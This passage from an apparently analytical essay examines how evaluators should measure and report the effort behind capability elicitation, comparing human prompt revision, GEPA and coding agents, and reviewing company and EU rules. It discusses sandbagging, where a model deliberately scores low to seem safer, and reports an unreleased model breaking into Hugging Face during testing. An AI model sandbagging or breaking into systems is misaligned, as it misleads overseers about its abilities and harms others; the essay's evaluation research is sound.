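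The declaration itself is weaker evidence. Someone who barely tried can honestly say she knows of no easy improvement, so readers still need to know what she did. The second team's failure is informative only if that team made a serious effort, so it must report its budget and methods too. A retrospective check may come after a company has released the model. It can then correct the record and show how far to trust the evaluator's next declaration, but it can't inform the decision to release.

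### When elicitation can bound risk

A company that uses a low score to argue that a model is safe needs the score to be an upper bound on what the model will do once people can use it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* splits this problem into misuse by people and danger from the model's own behavior.

For misuse, the evaluator's team stands in for the attackers, so it should be at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and are likely to be more skilled. Under this argument, the curve has to extend past what a plausible attacker could spend, and the score at that point has to be acceptably low, but the curve doesn't have to be flat. If attackers could spend $5,000 on a search, a curve that ends at $500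 is inadequate even if its last few points are level.

The bound holds only while conditions stay the same. Better scaffolds and training methods may appear after the evaluation, and no red team can match everything the research community will invent. Redwood Research therefore suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can then respond to a worse result. A developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back, so it would have to forecast the improvements before release.

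Bounding the model's own behavior is harder. A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test to seem safer. A search over prompts could then produce a flat curve at whatever level the model chose. People may also not think of the best strategy. On RE-Bench, AI agents ran the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, so making them imitate human working habits might have lowered their scores.

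Redwood Research's main remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, using separate tasks for training and testing. This can fail if the model sandbags only on the test tasks, if people can't recognize its best work, or if there are too few training examples. Developers can check the method on password-locked models, which hide a known ability. But this can only show that fine-tuning recovers abilities the developers already knew about, and a model trained to underperform may not behave like one that chose to.

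## Which unit fits which purpose

The four ways of reporting effort can give conflicting results for the same search. They differ in whether effort means the resources an evaluator used or what she tried, whether earlier work counts, and whether one number is enough for every reader. These differences are an inference from what each measure includes.

### Three searches in five different orders

In an invented comparison, three evaluators try to improve the same model's score on the same kind of task.

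- A person makes 12 revisions over 60 hours and scores each on 50 tasks, using 600 metric calls.
- A light GEPA run with 100 validation tasks uses about 1,330 calls and accepts six candidates.
- A coding agent runs 80 experiments in one session and scores each on 25 tasks, using 2,000 calls.

Suppose GEPA takes one hour of human work to set up and the agent takes two. After the starting evaluation and six accepted rewrites, GEPA has enough calls left to try 99 rewrites that it rejects, for a total of 105 iterations.

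| Measure | Person | GEPA | Agent | Order, most to least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 12 revisions | 105 passes | 1 session | GEPA, person, agent |
| Candidates, without GEPA's rejected rewrites | 12 | 6 | 80 | Agent, person, GEPA |
| Candidates, with GEPA's rejected rewrites | 12 | 105 | 80 | GEPA, agent, person |
| Metric calls | 600 | 1,330 | 2,000 | Agent, GEPA, person |
| Human hours | 60 | 1 | 2 | Person, agent, GEPA |
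| Validation tasks | 50 | 100 | 25 | GEPA, person, agent |

The table's rows put the three searches in five of the six possible orders, so each evaluator could truthfully claim to have made the most effort by choosing which row to report. GEPA moves from last place to first when the count of candidates includes rejected rewrites, and the agent's count would rise from 1 iteration to 80 if each experiment counted as an iteration.

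The agent uses the most metric calls, but its development score is the least trustworthy. The earlier formula for selection luck, with a per-item variance of 0.1, gives an expected false gain of about 15 points for the agent, 7 for the person and 4 for GEPA.

### What was spent and what was tried

Human hours and optimizer budgets measure the resources used in a search. A log of revisions or candidates records what the search tried. Validation-set size measures neither, but it affects how well the search can identify good candidates.

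Converting all spending to money gives each search a single figure, but their order then depends on the price of a metric call. If labor costs $100 an hour and a call costs $1, the person's search is the most expensive at $6,600, followed by the agent's at $2,200 and GEPA's at $1,430. If a call costs $10, as it might for a long task with many steps, the person's search is the cheapest at $12,000, while GEPA's costs $13,400 and the agent's $20,200. These totals leave out the cost of writing prompts and the coding agent's own tokens.

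Spending shows who could afford to repeat the result, but it is a poor guide to how close a low score is to the model's limit. The agent's 80 experiments could be 80 wordings of one instruction, while the person's 12 revisions could address 12 different causes of failure. In that case, the person's low score would be better evidence of a limit, even though it rests on less than a third as many metric calls.

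Counting attempts is hard because someone has to decide which attempts are really different. Software can count metric calls without that judgment, which is probably the best reason to prefer budgets when evaluators don't trust each other's descriptions.

### Where to start counting

A search nearly always builds on earlier work, such as a tuned starting prompt, a prompt written for another model or task, or the development of the optimizer itself. If the person in the comparison started from a prompt that a colleague had spent 200 hours tuning, a figure of 60 hours would cover less than a quarter of the total effort.

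Liu and colleagues started every search in their BudgetAPO tests from the same five words, so no method benefited from a better starting prompt. That is sensible for comparing optimizers, but an evaluator who needs the highest score would start from a prompt that already works, and the search may then gain very little. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts, the held-out gains were under five points. Readers can't tell from such a gain alone whether the search was weak or the earlier work had already found most of the improvement.

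A prompt optimized for one task may not help on another. Liu and colleagues tested optimized prompts on five tasks and found an average gain of 7.1 points on the task each prompt was written for and an average loss of 0.3 points on the others. But prompts written for either of the two instruction-following benchmarks, CollIE and IFBench, also helped on the other, with gains of 19 and 12 points. Transfer between models can be just as uneven. Leins and colleagues found that a prompt GEPA had tuned with DeepSeek raised DeepSeek's programming score but lowered GLM's. The hours spent optimizing a prompt are therefore a poor guide to how much it will help on a different task or model.

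The effort spent developing the optimizer is the easiest to overlook. Liu and colleagues tested different settings for BudgetAPO on Gemma-4-31B, but the 250 calls in their main comparison don't include those tests. BudgetAPO beat the next-best method by 2.7 points on Gemma and by 1.0 to 1.4 points on the other four models. Developing the method on Gemma may explain some of the larger lead there, but a difference on one model is weak evidence, and the same default settings also won on the other four.

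An evaluator could reasonably start counting effort from the first time anyone chose a prompt, tool or setting by how well it worked with the model under test or on similar tasks, even if a colleague did that work the year before. She would give the name and version of any general-purpose software, such as GEPA or a public scaffold, but wouldn't count the time spent developing it.

She should also run a plain default prompt and the inherited configuration on the held-out tasks. Suppose they score 40% and 58% with a new model, and one further revision raises the score to 60%. A report of "one revision, two points gained" would be accurate but would omit the 18 points the inherited configuration had already gained over the default prompt. With 100 held-out tasks, scoring both extra configurations takes 200 metric calls.

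The main objection is that "similar tasks" has no clear boundary. An evaluator could tune a prompt on CollIE, call it general-purpose, and then report very little search effort on IFBench. Teams also forget where their scaffolds came from, so a team with good records would report more effort than one with poor records, even if both ran the same configuration. Testing the default and inherited configurations reduces the problem, because the scores reflect the benefit of the earlier work even when nobody knows how long it took.

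For misuse, the count should instead start from what is already public, because an attacker can download a public scaffold for free but would have to rebuild or steal a private one. An evaluator estimating the effort an attack would take should therefore use every public tool an attacker could, and count the work the attacker would still have to do.

### What different readers need

The measures are easier to choose between once the reader's question is clear.

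| Question | Most useful figures |
|---|---|
| Could an attacker afford to get this result? | Money, skilled hours and any private tools |
| Did two models get equal treatment? | The optimizer, its budget for each model and the starting prompts |
| How much of a development gain could be luck? | Number of candidates and validation tasks |
| Is a low score close to the model's limit? | Causes of failure addressed, and held-out scores at several levels of effort |

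There is still a case for reporting effort as a single number. It fits in a results table, and a regulator can set a minimum for it. If every evaluator used the same measure, readers could compare hundreds of evaluations without studying each log. The metric call is the best candidate because it means nearly the same thing across optimizers.

If the minimum were 1,000 metric calls, the person's search would fail to meet it, but an agent that scored 40 trivial variants on 25 tasks would pass. The minimum also wouldn't show how much labor either search took. Evaluators can take several figures from one log, so reporting four or five numbers takes little more work than reporting one. A single number is more defensible within one team that always uses the same optimizer, tasks and starting prompt.

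### Company and EU rules for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have the clearest purpose, which is to estimate what a malicious user could get from the model. Company policies and European rules reflect that purpose but describe the required effort differently.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes closest to addressing automated search. It lists prompt optimization among the ways to elicit a capability, along with fine-tuning, tools and multi-agent setups. Under the framework, evaluators should also extrapolate from the resources they used for elicitation to those available to the actors in the relevant threat model (the company's description of who might cause harm and how).

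Microsoft does not give a unit for those resources or explain how to extrapolate. Suppose the threat model describes attackers with $10,000 for computing and 500 hours of skilled labor. In the invented comparison, at $1 a call, the person used 12% of those hours and 6% of the money, while the agent used almost none of the hours and 20% of the money. Both searches fall far short of the attackers' resources, and a limit on metric calls alone would not show how much labor or money went unused.

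Evaluators can extrapolate by measuring scores at several small budgets and extending the curve to the attackers' budget, but this can fail badly. GEPA's average score on Gemma-4-31B hardly changed between 100 and 300 calls, so extending the curve would have missed the five points it gained by 1,000 calls. Testing at the attackers' full budget is safer when the evaluator has the resources.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a target for the result of elicitation instead of the resources used. Evaluations should approximate the full capability that an adversary in the threat model could extract. OpenAI therefore uses the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolds. It also adjusts the effort to the attackers' access, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. The section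 on measuring capabilities does not mention prompt optimization or set a unit of effort.

OpenAI treats the result of any one elicitation effort as a lower bound, because scaffolds and methods keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty but gives no formula. The size of the allowance for uncertainty matters because a low score can end the assessment. If scores on the automated tests stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. If a search returned its starting prompt unchanged, the resulting score could contribute to that decision unless someone checked what the search had done.

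This text may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considers its framework unsuited to the systems it is now building. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin does not say whether weak elicitation contributed to the underestimate. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described an unfinished framework for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 text by early December.

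OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European rules, also treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

The European rules come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The summary lists prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and more computing at test time as examples, but doesn't specify how much effort is required.

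Requiring a state-of-the-art method does not guarantee a thorough search. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GEPA, a modern optimizer, usually returned the starting prompt when given 250 calls. An evaluator who ran it that way could claim to have used an advanced method, but the requirement to minimize under-elicitation should rule out such a small search.

The Code also calls for elicitation to match ordinary use, which the company provisions on elicitation leave out. A biology company might run the model in a carefully built scaffold that few attackers could make, while a lone attacker might spend weeks on jailbreaks that no customer would try. One search is unlikely to represent both, so the evaluator may need a separate statement of effort for each.

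Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance with any of these provisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria and found a median of 18%. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A commitment to match attackers' resources would be easier to enforce if the company had to state those resources in dollars and hours.

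GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found a similar problem in Europe. Companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, so their results are hard to compare. But regulators no longer have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can request technical documentation and run its own evaluations (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In principle, it could ask for an optimizer's full log and rerun the search with a larger budget.

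### An experiment to compare the units

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by having several optimizers and human teams improve the same models on the same tasks. They would record every measure of effort and test which one best predicts the gain on held-out data.

Liu and colleagues provide a partial template. They ran six optimizers with five models on seven benchmarks, three times each, for 630 searches in all. Every search had the same 250-call limit, so the comparison can't show how well the number of calls predicts gains. But the average gain under that limit was 4.5 points for BudgetAPO and 1.0 for GEPA, a difference that a call count would miss. The second-best optimizer also varied by model, and each runner-up finished fourth or worse on some other model, so an experiment with only one model could give a misleading answer.

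A new experiment might run four automated methods, including a coding agent, with four budgets on five sets of tasks, using two models and three repeats, for a total of 480 searches. Eight human teams could each work on every set of tasks for 20 hours, for a total of 800 team-hours. They would save their configurations after 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours on each set. All methods and teams would start from the same prompt, and the teams would not use optimizers.

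The researchers should assign budgets and validation-set sizes at random. Evaluators often work longest on the tasks where progress is hardest, so in records of ordinary work, more effort could be associated with smaller gains. Random assignment avoids this problem and separates the effect of a larger budget from that of a larger validation set, which tend to increase together. The teams should work through the tasks in different orders, because they will get better with practice.

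The test sets would have to be large. With a per-item variance of 0.1, reducing the standard error of a gain to 1 point takes 1,000 held-out tasks. Many of the gains in earlier studies were smaller than 3 points.

Within one optimizer, more metric calls usually go with larger gains, so almost any measure of budget would seem to predict gains well. A harder test is to leave one method out, fit the relationship between effort and gain on the others, and check how well it predicts the missing method's results. If metric calls passed this test, readers could compare a GEPA run with a coding agent's session by their budgets alone. If the number of causes addressed predicted better, evaluators would have reason to put work into sorting failures the way METR does. If every measure failed, readers would need to know which optimizer was used to interpret any effort figure. Metric calls will most likely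 fail, given the difference between GEPA and BudgetAPO at 250 calls.

The human teams would let researchers estimate how many metric calls it takes to match an hour of reading failures, which no existing comparison of optimizers does. If teams typically gained as much in ten hours as GEPA did with 2,000 calls, an evaluator could at least compare the two kinds of effort on similar tasks. The rate would depend on the teams' skill, so the researchers should include both newcomers and professional scaffold builders.

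Even with a measure that predicts gains, a company would not know what an attacker could afford or how close any search came to the model's limit. The performance of the best configuration found in the experiment would be only a lower bound on that limit. Including some password-locked models would help with this, because the researchers would know what ability each search had failed to find.
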